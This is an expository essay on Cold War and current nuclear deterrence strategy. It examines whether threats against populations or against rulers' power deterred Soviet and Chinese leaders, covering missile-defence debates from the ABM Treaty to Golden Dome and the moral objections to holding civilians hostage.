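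McNamara's staff could estimate deaths and ruined factories, but these losses would deter Soviet leaders only if the leaders cared about them. Payne argues that they cared more about their own power. If he is right, the margin is less reassuring. The calculation also left out whether an American president would really retaliate, so it showed only that the United States could inflict these losses.

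### American and European hostages

McNamara recognised that Soviet planners could make the same calculation about the United States, and that Americans were in some ways more exposed. The ten largest American cities held 25% of the country's population, while it took more than a hundred Soviet cities to reach the same share. In the 1964 estimates, a hundred Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 88 million Americans, or 42% of the population, and eight hundred would kill 164 million. These warheads were ten times as powerful as the American ones in the earlier table, but McNamara attributed the high death toll from the first hundred mainly to the concentration of people in large cities.

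For years, though, the Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach those cities. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists 44 Soviet intercontinental missiles, 97 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers, with about 300 warheads in total, compared with more than 6,000 American warheads. These figures probably overstate the threat, because most of the submarines' missiles had a range of only 350 nautical miles and the submarines had to surface to fire them. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, later said that the Soviet Union had only 60 or 70 "truly strategic weapons" during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

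According to estimates in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, the Soviet Union had 709 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles in 1966, about twice its number of intercontinental ones. With ranges of roughly 1,000 and 2,200 nautical miles, these missiles could hit London or Paris but not New York. The Soviet Union could therefore hold America's allies hostage before it could reliably do the same to Americans.

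In its 1962 estimates, the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected 115 million deaths in Western Europe and 75 million in the United States if the Soviet Union struck first at both military and urban targets. Part of the gap comes from an assumption that most Americans would have improvised protection against fallout and that Western Europeans would have none. The estimates also implied that an American president could not protect Europe by attacking early. Even if the United States struck first and caught the Soviet Union by surprise, a war against both kinds of target was expected to kill 40 million people in Western Europe and 38 million in the United States.

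This hostage differed from a Soviet city because the government being deterred did not rule the people who would die. The threat to Paris could restrain Washington only if American leaders cared what happened there. They had good reason to care, because they had promised to defend Western Europe, and McNamara included allied societies among those his forces were meant to protect. He expected China to take a similar course. It was unlikely to have an intercontinental missile before the mid-1970s, so he thought it would first build a medium-range one, which could threaten its neighbours and American bases in the region.

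The Soviet Union was meanwhile building more missiles that could reach the United States. McNamara expected it to have between 660 and 1,000 of them by 1971, alongside at least 546 shorter-range launchers. Europe was still exposed, and defending it with nuclear weapons now meant putting American cities at risk too. Feiveson and colleagues wrote that from the early 1970s, once Soviet forces were certain to survive an American attack, the promise to defend Europe this way had been "largely a matter of doctrine and faith".

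## Whether rulers fear for their people or for their power

Some communist rulers had already let millions of their own people die, which was a reason to doubt that they would mind losing a city. Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union until 1953, imposed farm policies that led to a famine that killed more than five million people in 1932 and 1933. His police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938. In China, Mao Zedong's attempt at rapid industrialisation led to a famine that killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961, but he stayed in power, as Stalin had.

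Rulers who accept deaths on this scale may still fear a nuclear attack. The famines mostly killed peasants and left the ruling party, the army and the factories intact. Stalin exported grain to pay for industrial machinery while people starved. A nuclear attack would have destroyed the machinery as well, so his record does not show how he would have weighed that loss.

### Mao on losing half of humanity

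Mao seemed to say outright that he could accept mass deaths in a nuclear war. In the wording printed in Time's *Instant Wisdom*, he said that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain, "imperialism would be razed to the ground" and the whole world would become socialist.

Mao did say something close to this, at a conference of communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957. He guessed that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or possibly more (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, 1957). He called the prospect "very scary" but thought that losing half "would not be that bad". He said imperialism would be gone and the population would recover in fifty or a hundred years. Mao also edited a version for publication, *Remarks at Meeting for Representatives of Communist and Workers' Parties* (1957), which may be why the wording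 varies. In the unedited speech he also called for fifteen years of peace, by the end of which he thought China might overtake Britain.

Mao told the conference that he had argued the point with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong’s Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954), the Chinese record of one of their conversations, contains no remark about half of humanity. Mao did tell Nehru that a third world war would kill hundreds of millions, and that the atomic bomb differed from swords and rifles only in killing more people. Nehru objected that this argument could make wars sound welcome, and Mao eventually agreed that it was "best that no wars are fought". He may have made the harsher remark at another meeting. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in a memoir quoted by Indian Defence Review that he had known since the talks with Nehru how willing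 Mao was to sacrifice his own citizens.

China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, and Mao told the conference that it had only grenades. A leader in that position has good reason to sound unafraid, as John Marshal perhaps had when King Stephen threatened his son. Mao's remarks are authentic, but it is unclear from them alone whether he meant what he said.

### Carter's directive and the countervailing strategy

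American officials could not count on every ruler caring about his population, and from the early 1970s they paid more attention to what else they could threaten. They also wanted the president to have options short of an all-out attack, because an enemy might not believe he would order one.

Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015) describes a directive that President Richard Nixon signed in January 1974. If war came, American forces would at first spare the centres of Soviet political leadership so that the United States could bargain by threatening to destroy them, which made the leaders themselves hostages. The new policy exempted the "population per se" from targeting, but not the places where people worked. Detailed guidance issued that April called for moderate damage to about 70% of the enemy's war-supporting economy, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial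 Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012).

President Jimmy Carter replaced Nixon's directive with his own on 25 July 1980. The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, usually shortened to PD-59, set out what Carter's Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, called the countervailing strategy. Soviet leaders considering an attack should see no plausible outcome that would count as victory by any plausible definition. If they attacked anyway, the United States should be able to stop them from achieving their aims and make them lose more than they gained. The strategy therefore combined deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment.

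PD-59 required plans that could direct most of the first response at "military and control targets". These included nuclear weapons, command posts, armies on the move and factories that directly supported the fighting. Planners also had to prepare separate attacks on the political control system and on industry in general, which the president could order at once or hold back for a long time. They were to limit damage to cities and their inhabitants where they could do so and still destroy the target. But the directive also required that enough weapons survive to attack a broader set of urban and industrial targets, so Soviet cities remained hostages.

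Carter's advisers were divided over what Soviet leaders feared. At a White House meeting on 4 April 1979, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, agreed that the threat to the Soviet population deterred those leaders most, but Brown disagreed. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979) records Spurgeon Keeny of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saying three weeks later that the threat to cities and industry as a whole mattered most for deterrence. Brzezinski still went on to help create PD-59, largely because he thought that being able to fight only an all-out war made such a war more likely.

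### The case for threatening a ruler's power

The strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne went further than Carter in *Victory Is Possible*, a 1980 Foreign Policy article which argued that Soviet leaders would most fear the destruction of their political system. They proposed strikes on the leadership, its communications and the KGB, the Soviet security service, and thought such a centralised state might collapse without them. They also wanted missile defences and shelters for Americans, because a president who expected to lose 100 million citizens could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war.

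In 1983 a presidential commission chaired by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, also concluded that the United States had to threaten the Soviet leaders' "tools of control and power". It listed command bunkers, missile silos and nuclear weapons stores, and said the Soviet leaders' actions had shown that they valued these most. Payne quotes the commission at length and applies its conclusion to today's rulers in Moscow and Beijing. He argues that an American planner has to threaten what the opponent values, whether or not it is convenient to attack.

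Soviet spending on bunkers is weaker evidence than the commission suggested. The United States built bunkers for its leaders too. A government that expects an attack on its leaders will build bunkers for them whether or not it cares about everyone else, and sheltering a few thousand officials costs far less than sheltering 250 million citizens.

Soviet leaders may have valued their power most and still valued their cities enough to be deterred by a threat to destroy them. The threatener only has to threaten something whose loss would outweigh the gain, even if the actor values something else more. Payne answers that an opponent facing a badly chosen threat could still decide that some aggression is worth the risk. This argument is most convincing when the opponent badly wants something or doubts that the threatener will act. It gives less reason to think that the threat of destruction on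 McNamara's scale would have failed to deter Soviet leaders.

The limited evidence from the Soviet side suggests that its leaders were afraid. General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff officer, later told American interviewers about a 1972 briefing on the likely effects of an American first strike. The staff estimated that 80 million people would die and that the country would lose most of its industry and nearly all its military strength. In the exercise that followed, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich remembered him turning pale and asking repeatedly whether it was really safe. This is one man's recollection, and it cannot show which loss frightened Brezhnev, because the briefing covered people, factories and armed forces together. The National Security Archive says that studies since the Cold War also suggest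 that Soviet military leaders did not believe either side could win. If so, Carter's planners had exaggerated the Soviet belief in victory that PD-59 was meant to counter.

### What is left for a ruler to rule

People who doubt that power and population are separate hostages point out that a ruler needs a country to rule. A Soviet general secretary who came out of his bunker to find Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev in ruins would have lost most of what made his office worth holding. He would have had few factories to supply an army and few officials to carry out his orders. Even a ruler who cared only about power would therefore have a reason to protect cities. He would not have the same reason to protect every citizen, and might give up a remote province quite easily.

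Carrying out a threat against the leaders could also kill the people able to end the war. When newspapers reported on PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. The year before, David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, had privately asked whether Soviet reserve forces would fire automatically once the top leaders were gone. Walter Slocombe of the Defense Department suggested that planners could distinguish military command posts from the political leadership. Brown thought that attacking command posts might make it harder for the Soviet Union to use its reserve efficiently.

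Aaron's worry turned out to be reasonable. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch orders to its missiles even if an attack killed the leaders in Moscow. Perimeter reportedly still depended on officers in a protected bunker, but it reduced what the United States could gain by killing those leaders.

Leaders are also much harder to find than cities. Brown told the April 1979 meeting that the United States did not know where Soviet leaders would be in a war or how they would run it. American weapons were aimed at their peacetime offices and known bunkers, but he could not be sure there were no other bunkers. He thought a successful attack on the leadership would have to come very early in a war. But if the United States killed the leaders that early, it could no longer hold them hostage, and they were the people it needed to persuade.

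Brzezinski wanted planners to work out how to do more damage to ethnic Russians than to other groups, so that Soviet leaders would fear the breakup of the state. Brown doubted that anyone could predict whether the regions would "fly apart or rally round the flag". If the United States spared a region and it stayed loyal, Soviet leaders could use its resources to continue the war.

Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, worried that reports of a new emphasis on leaders and command posts would make the Soviet Union feel more vulnerable and the nuclear balance less stable. As in Schelling's gunfighter problem, a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to shoot first. Payne replies that no leader would start a war certain to destroy him in order to avoid one that only might, any more than he would jump off a ledge for fear of being pushed.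 He adds that the United States threatened Soviet forces for decades without provoking such an attack. His reply works for a leader who still thinks war can be avoided, but less well for one who believes missiles are already heading for his command posts.

### Moscow and the price of France

Britain could threaten both Soviet citizens and the Soviet leaders' power by targeting Moscow, so it did not have to choose between them. The Moscow criterion, as officials called it, required British forces to be able to destroy the Soviet capital without American help. About eight million people lived there, only around 3% of the Soviet population and far short of McNamara's thresholds. But Moscow also contained the ministries, the Communist Party headquarters, the KGB and the General Staff. A Soviet leader would therefore want to save the city whether he cared about ordinary Muscovites or only about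 running the state.

The Moscow criterion was expensive to meet because Moscow was the only Soviet city with a working missile defence, and Britain could be sure of having only one missile submarine at sea at any time, carrying 16 Polaris missiles. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme that added decoys and other devices to help the warheads get through. Chevaline entered service in 1982. In the late 1970s officials considered threatening other large cities instead, because they would have been easier to hit. In 1980 the government said publicly that its concept of deterrence was to threaten "key aspects of Soviet state power", without saying which ones.

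Soviet leaders could have left Moscow before an attack, though they could not have taken much of the government with them. Stone's objection also applied especially strongly to the Moscow criterion, because if the leaders stayed and Britain carried out its threat, it might kill everyone who could order a ceasefire.

French strategists in the 1960s asked how much damage would outweigh the value of conquering France. A Soviet government might risk a great deal to defeat the United States, but it would gain less from conquering France, so a smaller threat could be enough to deter it. In the deterrence formula, L can be lower if B is lower. President Charles de Gaulle reportedly said that nobody would lightly attack a country able to kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million Frenchmen, supposing there were that many.

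This reasoning works without knowing what Soviet leaders valued most, but only if they valued what France threatened. It also assumes that the Soviet Union would gain only France by attacking it. In a war for all of Europe, the Soviet Union might have had much more at stake. A French president would also have had to order retaliation knowing that the Soviet reply could destroy his country.

French governments later moved away from describing the threat as one against cities. In February 2020 President Emmanuel Macron said that France could do unacceptable damage to an attacker's centres of political, economic and military power. Most such centres are in or near cities, so the targets may have changed less than the new description implies.

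### American policy and the new dispute

The United States has said since the 1970s that it does not target civilians as such. Defense Secretary Elliot Richardson told Congress this in April 1973. In 1986 one of his successors, Caspar Weinberger, said that deliberately attacking the Soviet population would be "neither moral nor prudent". He wanted to threaten the Soviet leaders themselves and their military power, political control and war industry. In 2013 the Defense Department reported that nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict, and that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment, and the department's 2024 report on nuclear strategy continues the policy.

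The dispute revived as China built up its nuclear forces and Russia threatened to use its own. In 2023 a commission set up by Congress called for a larger and more capable American arsenal. In an essay published that December, Payne answers commentators who wanted to deter attacks on American cities by threatening "retaliation in kind". One suggested that about 100 warheads able to hit enemy cities would be enough. This would be much cheaper than threatening hundreds of silos and bunkers, and supporters hoped it would help prevent an arms race. Acton separately objects to threatening nuclear forces because he worries about escalation.

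Payne thinks the savings are the real attraction. He doubts that American restraint would influence Russia or China, and quotes Brown on the Soviet Union: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build." The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which Payne co-founded, reprinted parts of the Scowcroft Commission's report because it considered them relevant again.

Payne writes that there is no sign Moscow values its civilian population "most highly", and that the same appears true of Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party. Even if he is right, both governments might give up a great deal to avoid losing their largest cities. The disagreement about what these rulers value affects how many weapons the United States needs. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

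### How much difference the target makes

A policy of not targeting civilians would matter less if attacks on other targets killed nearly as many of them. In April 1977 Brzezinski asked Brown how many Soviet citizens would die if the United States aimed at them directly. Brown (1977), in *Single Integrated Operational Plan SIOP Targeting Philosophy*, answered that about 115 million would die, or 44% of the population, compared with about 84.5 million, or 33%, in the largest attack in the existing war plan, which was aimed mainly at industry. The industrial attack would kill nearly three-quarters as many. Part of the difference arose because Brown's estimate for targeting people included several hundred weapons that the plan assigned to military targets.

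*The Effects of Nuclear War* collected other government estimates from the 1970s, all of which assume American retaliation after a Soviet first strike. The military targets in the second row include major political and military leadership sites.

| Soviet targets attacked | Share of population killed if people stay where they are | Share killed if cities are evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces only | up to 5% | up to 2% |
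| Nuclear forces and other military targets | 15–24% | 6–9% |
| All of these and the economy | 20–40% | 9–14% |
| All of these and the population itself | 40–50% | 22–26% |

An attack aimed only at nuclear forces, military bases and leaders could therefore kill almost as large a share of the population as McNamara had required for assured destruction. According to the study, its comparisons were more reliable than its totals, because the calculations left out many things that would probably have raised the number of deaths.

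Payne argues that estimates like these exaggerate the harm because they do not assume a serious effort to spare civilians. He cites General Bernard Rogers, the NATO commander, who said in 1986 that he would not fire a nuclear weapon into a city, or at a nearby target if the strike would kill a large percentage of the civilians. Choosing targets narrowly can greatly reduce the number of deaths. Slocombe told the April 1979 meeting that an attack limited to war-supporting industry might kill 10 to 15 million people if planners took no care to avoid deaths, and Brown thought that with care the number could be quite low.

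Small attacks, however, may achieve little. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American long-range missile silos would kill about 800,000 civilians, assuming one warhead per silo and extensive shelters. *Limited Nuclear War*, a Scientific American article by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, argued that an attack designed to destroy the missiles would do far more harm. Two one-megaton explosions at ground level on each of the 150 silos at a single base in Missouri could spread fallout lethal even to people indoors as far as the Illinois–Indiana border, or as far as Virginia in stronger winds. Drell and von Hippel concluded that any attack that did appreciable damage to American nuclear forces would also kill very large numbers of civilians, and they expected the same of an American attack on the Soviet Union.

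Targeting the population adds the most deaths when people have evacuated the cities. If they stay, the high estimate of deaths from an attack on military and economic targets overlaps with the low estimate for one that also targets the population. After an evacuation, adding the population to the target list roughly doubles the estimated deaths. But while factories and ministries would stay in place, the attacker would have to find people scattered across the countryside, and Brown warned that planners who guessed wrong could waste a great many weapons.

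## Leaving populations undefended, and the moral objection

Evacuating a city before a nuclear attack could save most of its people, but it could also look like preparation to start a war. The people of Moscow helped to deter their government only while American weapons could kill them. If Soviet leaders sent them to the countryside, the leaders would have less to lose, which would lower L in the deterrence formula. American officials who saw the evacuation would have to guess whether the Soviet Union feared an attack or was planning one.

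Schelling approved of weapons that could hurt only people because they gave nobody a reason to shoot first. If he was right, a government that protects its citizens from those weapons with shelters or missile defences may make war more likely. Many people found this the hardest part of nuclear deterrence to accept.

### Shelters and evacuation

In *The Extortionist's Doctrine*, Scarry (2024) attacks deterrence and recounts two problems that Schelling saw with fallout shelters. A government that told people to take shelter would reveal that it expected war. People could also tolerate only a limited time inside, so a government that sent them in too early might feel pressure to start the war before they had to come out.

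By the mid-1970s American officials were worried about Soviet civil defence. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reported that the Soviet Union planned to evacuate its cities before the fighting began, was building shelters in outlying areas and required training for well over half its population. At a hearing published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Senator William Proxmire wondered whether Soviet leaders were willing to fight a nuclear war or feared that American strength made one unavoidable.

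Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, told the same hearing that the United States had left its people exposed, and that the Soviet Union might attack American forces and then use the American population "as a hostage to deter retaliation". He thought a civil defence programme would be the cheapest and quickest remedy, but that the public would not support one. The administration was proposing to cut the civil defence budget by about a quarter.

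Nitze's scenario depended on a successful Soviet evacuation. The government would have had to move tens of millions of people in view of American satellites, which would have given the United States time to put its forces on alert. The factories would have stayed behind, and an attack on them would still have killed millions.

### The price of protection

In the early 1960s, Pentagon analysts calculated how many Americans the government could save in a nuclear war and what it would cost. *Damage Limiting* (1964), by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes a hypothetical war in 1970, when the country would have 210 million people. In this scenario, the Soviet Union hits American military targets with 5,000 megatons and American cities with 400 five-megaton missiles.

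| Total spending | What it buys | People who survive | Industry that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Existing buildings only | 30% | 37% |
| $5.8 billion | Fallout shelter for everyone | 52% | 37% |
| $15.1 billion | Shelters, and missile and bomber defences for 15 areas | 58% | 45% |
| $23.2 billion | The same for 30 areas | 62% | 50% |
| $35.9 billion | The same for 60 areas | 66% | 57% |

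The shelters would save about 46 million people at roughly $125 per person saved. Defending 60 areas with interceptors as well would save another 29 million, but at about $1,000 per person. One problem was that interceptors raise the number of missiles needed to destroy a city, so a well-informed attacker would hit undefended places first and defended ones only if he had missiles to spare.

The Soviet Union could also build more missiles, at about $25 million each. To offset each additional missile, the United States would have to spend $140 million if it wanted 60% of its industry to survive, or $500 million if it wanted 80% to survive.

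The analysts found that spending some of the money on destroying Soviet missiles before launch would do more good. Their example budget of $28.1 billion included $7.4 billion for about 1,000 Minuteman missiles aimed at Soviet missile sites. If everything worked, 69% of Americans would survive an attack by the whole Soviet force of 750 missiles, about 45 percentage points more than with no protection.

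The Minuteman missiles would help protect American cities only if the Soviet missiles meant for those cities were still on the ground. That could happen if the Soviet Union attacked military bases first and held those missiles back, or if the United States struck first. A Soviet planner could not tell which case the Americans had in mind, because shelters, interceptors and a thousand missiles aimed at Soviet missiles were also what a government would want before starting a nuclear war.

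### McNamara and the Joint Chiefs

On 6 December 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked President Johnson to approve Nike-X, a missile defence for 25 cities that would cost about $10 billion over ten years. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, said it might save 30 to 50 million lives, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966). He objected that without the system the government would deny many of its own people a chance to survive.

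McNamara asked Johnson to imagine that the United States built the system and the Soviet Union did not respond. If the United States then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans. Soviet leaders could not accept that position, so they would add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its own forces. McNamara expected each side to spend $30 billion to $40 billion over two decades and end up no better off.

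When Johnson asked, McNamara agreed that the United States would gain from a missile defence if the Soviet Union did not react, but he called the lack of a reaction "inconceivable". Wheeler thought nobody could predict the reaction with confidence. He also argued that responding would divert Soviet resources, and that a missile defence would show that the United States was not planning to strike first. McNamara's figures suggest that Soviet leaders would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

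The best evidence for McNamara's prediction was the United States' own response to the missile defence the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. It had developed Poseidon, a new submarine missile, to be sure of getting through. McNamara admitted that the Americans had "over-reacted" and said that the Soviet defences had not saved Soviet lives. This doesn't prove that the Soviet Union would have reacted in the same way, but McNamara could also cite an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate which concluded that it would have to.

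Soviet officials did not yet accept that defending people was dangerous. The *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) reported that they had heard the argument from Western scholars for years and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Johnson in June 1967, he was still shocked that McNamara had given a speech about offensive weapons being cheaper than defensive ones. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach to the problem.

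### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Five years later both governments agreed to leave most of their people without missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, banned any system that would defend a whole country, and any base for building one. The Department of State (1972) explained to President Nixon that each side could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which kept a government from combining them into one dense regional defence. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

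In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States kept a site in North Dakota that protected missile silos, but Congress soon closed the site. No American city had a missile defence, and Moscow's was thin. As early as 1970, CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union was scaling back its plans for Moscow because a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the system.

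The treaty's effect was largely to keep both populations hostage, and people often describe it as an agreement to do so, but this aim does not appear in its text. The preamble gives its purposes as slowing the competition in offensive weapons and reducing the risk of nuclear war. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defences would remove part of the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles. McNamara had made the same argument in 1966.

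Kissinger had held a different view three years earlier. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a May 1969 memorandum in which Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest. He argued that a ban would make Soviet retaliation deadlier, which he thought would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited system, partly to trade for Soviet concessions. But Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and in August 1969 the system survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. When the Americans then offered to limit defences to the two capitals, the Soviet negotiators showed more interest than the White House had probably expected. The United States later readily accepted a Soviet proposal to ban national missile defences.

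Some supporters of the treaty wanted to keep both populations exposed. Nixon and Kissinger seem to have accepted exposure more because an attainable agreement required it. The treaty also left each government free to protect its people with shelters, evacuation and defences against bombers, even though shelters were by far the cheapest way to save lives in the 1964 estimates.

### From Reagan's speech to Golden Dome

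President Ronald Reagan rejected the bargain on moral grounds. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983 he asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" He called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to pursue that goal. Reagan acknowledged in the same speech that others could see defences combined with offensive weapons as supporting an aggressive policy.

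The initiative included weapons in space, which the ABM Treaty banned. Reagan's lawyers reinterpreted the treaty to allow the weapons' development, but American officials who had negotiated it disputed this reading. President Bill Clinton's administration returned to the stricter one. By then Clinton had ended the programme, and the United States had not built the shield.

President George W. Bush's advisers saw the treaty as a Cold War relic that prevented the United States from building defences against Iraq and North Korea. Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, still considered it a source of stability. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. The United States then built only small defences. Official policy was to stay ahead of "rogue-nation threats" and accidental launches,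 and American cities remained exposed to Russia and China.

President Donald Trump set out to change this on 27 January 2025. His executive order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), called for a shield against attacks by any adversary, including interceptors in space. The programme is now called Golden Dome. The order required defences "postured to defeat a countervalue attack" and a list of places to protect first. It also promised to guarantee the American second strike. If the programme fully succeeded, the United States would protect its own population while still holding other countries' populations hostage, and a Russian or Chinese planner would face the situation that McNamara had asked Johnson to imagine.

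The programme is a long way from that. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a system broadly matching the order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About $720 billion would go on 7,800 interceptor satellites, each lasting only five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would still overwhelm the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reported that the budget office thought the system might even encourage a large attack, because a small one would fail.

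General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts the cost at $185 billion and says outside estimates misunderstand the design. In September 2026 he described a more modest first stage, due by 2028. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage would combine existing systems to protect American decision-makers from surprise attack and the country from rogue states. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests would begin in 2027.

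In November 2026 the Pentagon was still aiming for a first Golden Dome capability by the summer of 2028 and a finished system in 2035. It had already committed all the money it had for the system, nearly $25 billion. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that senators writing the next defence budget supported the idea but criticised the Pentagon for relying on one-off funding. They proposed adding $9.4 billion and asked for an independent cost estimate.

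### The moral argument

Reagan's question about saving lives assumed that there was something wrong with relying on revenge. The philosopher Steven Lee made a more exact charge in *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), which treats deterrence as a form of hostage-holding. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. Holding innocent people hostage is wrong, because it puts their lives at stake in order to control somebody else.
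2. A threat to destroy a city uses the innocent people who live there in this way.
3. The threat is therefore wrong, even if it works and nobody dies.

Paul Ramsey, an American Protestant theologian, had illustrated the last step in the 1960s. He imagined a holiday weekend when nobody died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly, because it would use the babies as a mere means of restraining the drivers.

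General Lee Butler, who once commanded all American strategic nuclear forces, came to a similar view after the Cold War. Scarry quotes him asking whether an entire society should answer for the decision of "a single demented leader". It is hardest to answer yes when the people under threat had no say in choosing that leader, as with Soviet citizens and with children in any country.

A government might reply that it is only bluffing. But a bluff works only if the enemy believes it, and the government has to train crews who intend to fire when ordered, even if the president never intends to give the order. Ramsey considered a bluff for a time and then dropped the idea. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka accepted that carrying out the threat would be wrong, but argued that intending to do so could still be right if the intention kept the occasion from arising.

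### Whether the hostages are worse off

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, answered Ramsey in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The babies tied to car bumpers in Ramsey's analogy would be cold and frightened, whereas the people of Moscow and New York went to work, raised families and seldom thought about the missiles. Walzer concluded that deterrence threatens people without making them captives, and that this helps explain why they put up with it so easily.

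A kidnapper takes away his victim's freedom and also puts her life at risk to influence someone else. Aiming missiles at a population does only the second, which weakens the comparison with ordinary kidnapping but still leaves one of the two wrongs. Schelling once described an arrangement that would do both. American children would spend their kindergarten year in Russia, and Russian children would spend theirs in the United States, with no class going home until the next had arrived. Scarry finds this "hideously ingenious", though the missiles already put the same children at risk at home.

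Scarry complains that Schelling never asked whether nuclear threats were moral. This is slightly overstated, since Schelling did defend weapons that could hurt only people, on the grounds that the threat may save more lives than any alternative. The people under threat may themselves be safer as a result, which is a reason to doubt that using them is wrong.

Whether they are safer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that threatening cities leaves a 1% chance of a war that kills 200 million people, and that giving up the threat leaves a 10% chance of a war that kills 10 million. Expected deaths are two million with the threat and one million without it. If the chance of war with the threat is only 0.1%, expected deaths with it fall to 200,000, and keeping it is a much better choice. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with either estimate of that chance, and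 McNamara later attributed the outcome of the Cuban Missile Crisis to luck.

Walzer called the threat a commitment to murder, and he did not think its good results made it innocent. But he thought that a country facing an enemy with nuclear weapons was in a permanent "supreme emergency", his term for a danger so great that a government may break the ordinary rules of war. He defended deterrence on that basis alone, and only until governments could find something better.

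The American Catholic bishops reached a similar compromise in *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter of May 1983. They condemned any deliberate attack on a city, even in retaliation for an attack on American cities, and saw no situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first. They nevertheless gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance, as long as it served only to prevent nuclear war and governments used the time to disarm. The bishops therefore accepted the possession of weapons whose most obvious use they had forbidden. If a Soviet leader had believed that the United States would observe these limits, it is not clear what he would have had to fear.

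Ramsey proposed aiming at military targets. He argued that an attack on them would still kill many civilians, and that fear of this would deter the enemy without anyone intending the deaths. Walzer objected that the deaths could hardly be unintended if the strategy depended on them. On Ramsey's account, a more accurate weapon that spared civilians would deter less. The bishops had a related doubt about the official assurance that the United States did not target civilians as such, because American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone.

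### Iklé and Wohlstetter

Fred Iklé, later one of Reagan's senior defence officials, thought that threatening civilians was bad strategy as well as immoral. His 1973 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?*, described the existing method of preventing nuclear war as resting on "the mass killing of hostages". That method also had to work every time. A threat of revenge can restrain a leader who is thinking clearly, but it does nothing to prevent an accident, a false alarm or an officer acting without orders. After such a mistake, the American government would have a plan for killing millions of people who had nothing to do with it.

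Iklé wanted both superpowers to give up forces that had to fire quickly, so that leaders would have time to find out what had happened. He also wanted to replace the threat to populations with one against military, industrial and transport targets. His point about accidents is hard to answer, because in the deterrence formula an accident has no B for the threat to outweigh. Walzer's objection to Ramsey's choice of targets can also be made to Iklé's.

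Albert Wohlstetter, whose work in the 1950s had done much to explain what a second strike required, attacked both the bishops and the defenders of assured destruction in *Bishops, Statesmen, and Other Strategists on the Bombing of Innocents* (1983). He argued that a threat to destroy Soviet cities would not stay believable for long, because carrying it out would lead to the destruction of American cities, and that the bishops had made matters worse by accepting the threat while ruling out the act. Wohlstetter thought new, more accurate weapons offered a better choice. They could destroy military targets with much smaller nuclear explosions, or with non-nuclear ones, so a president might be willing to use them.

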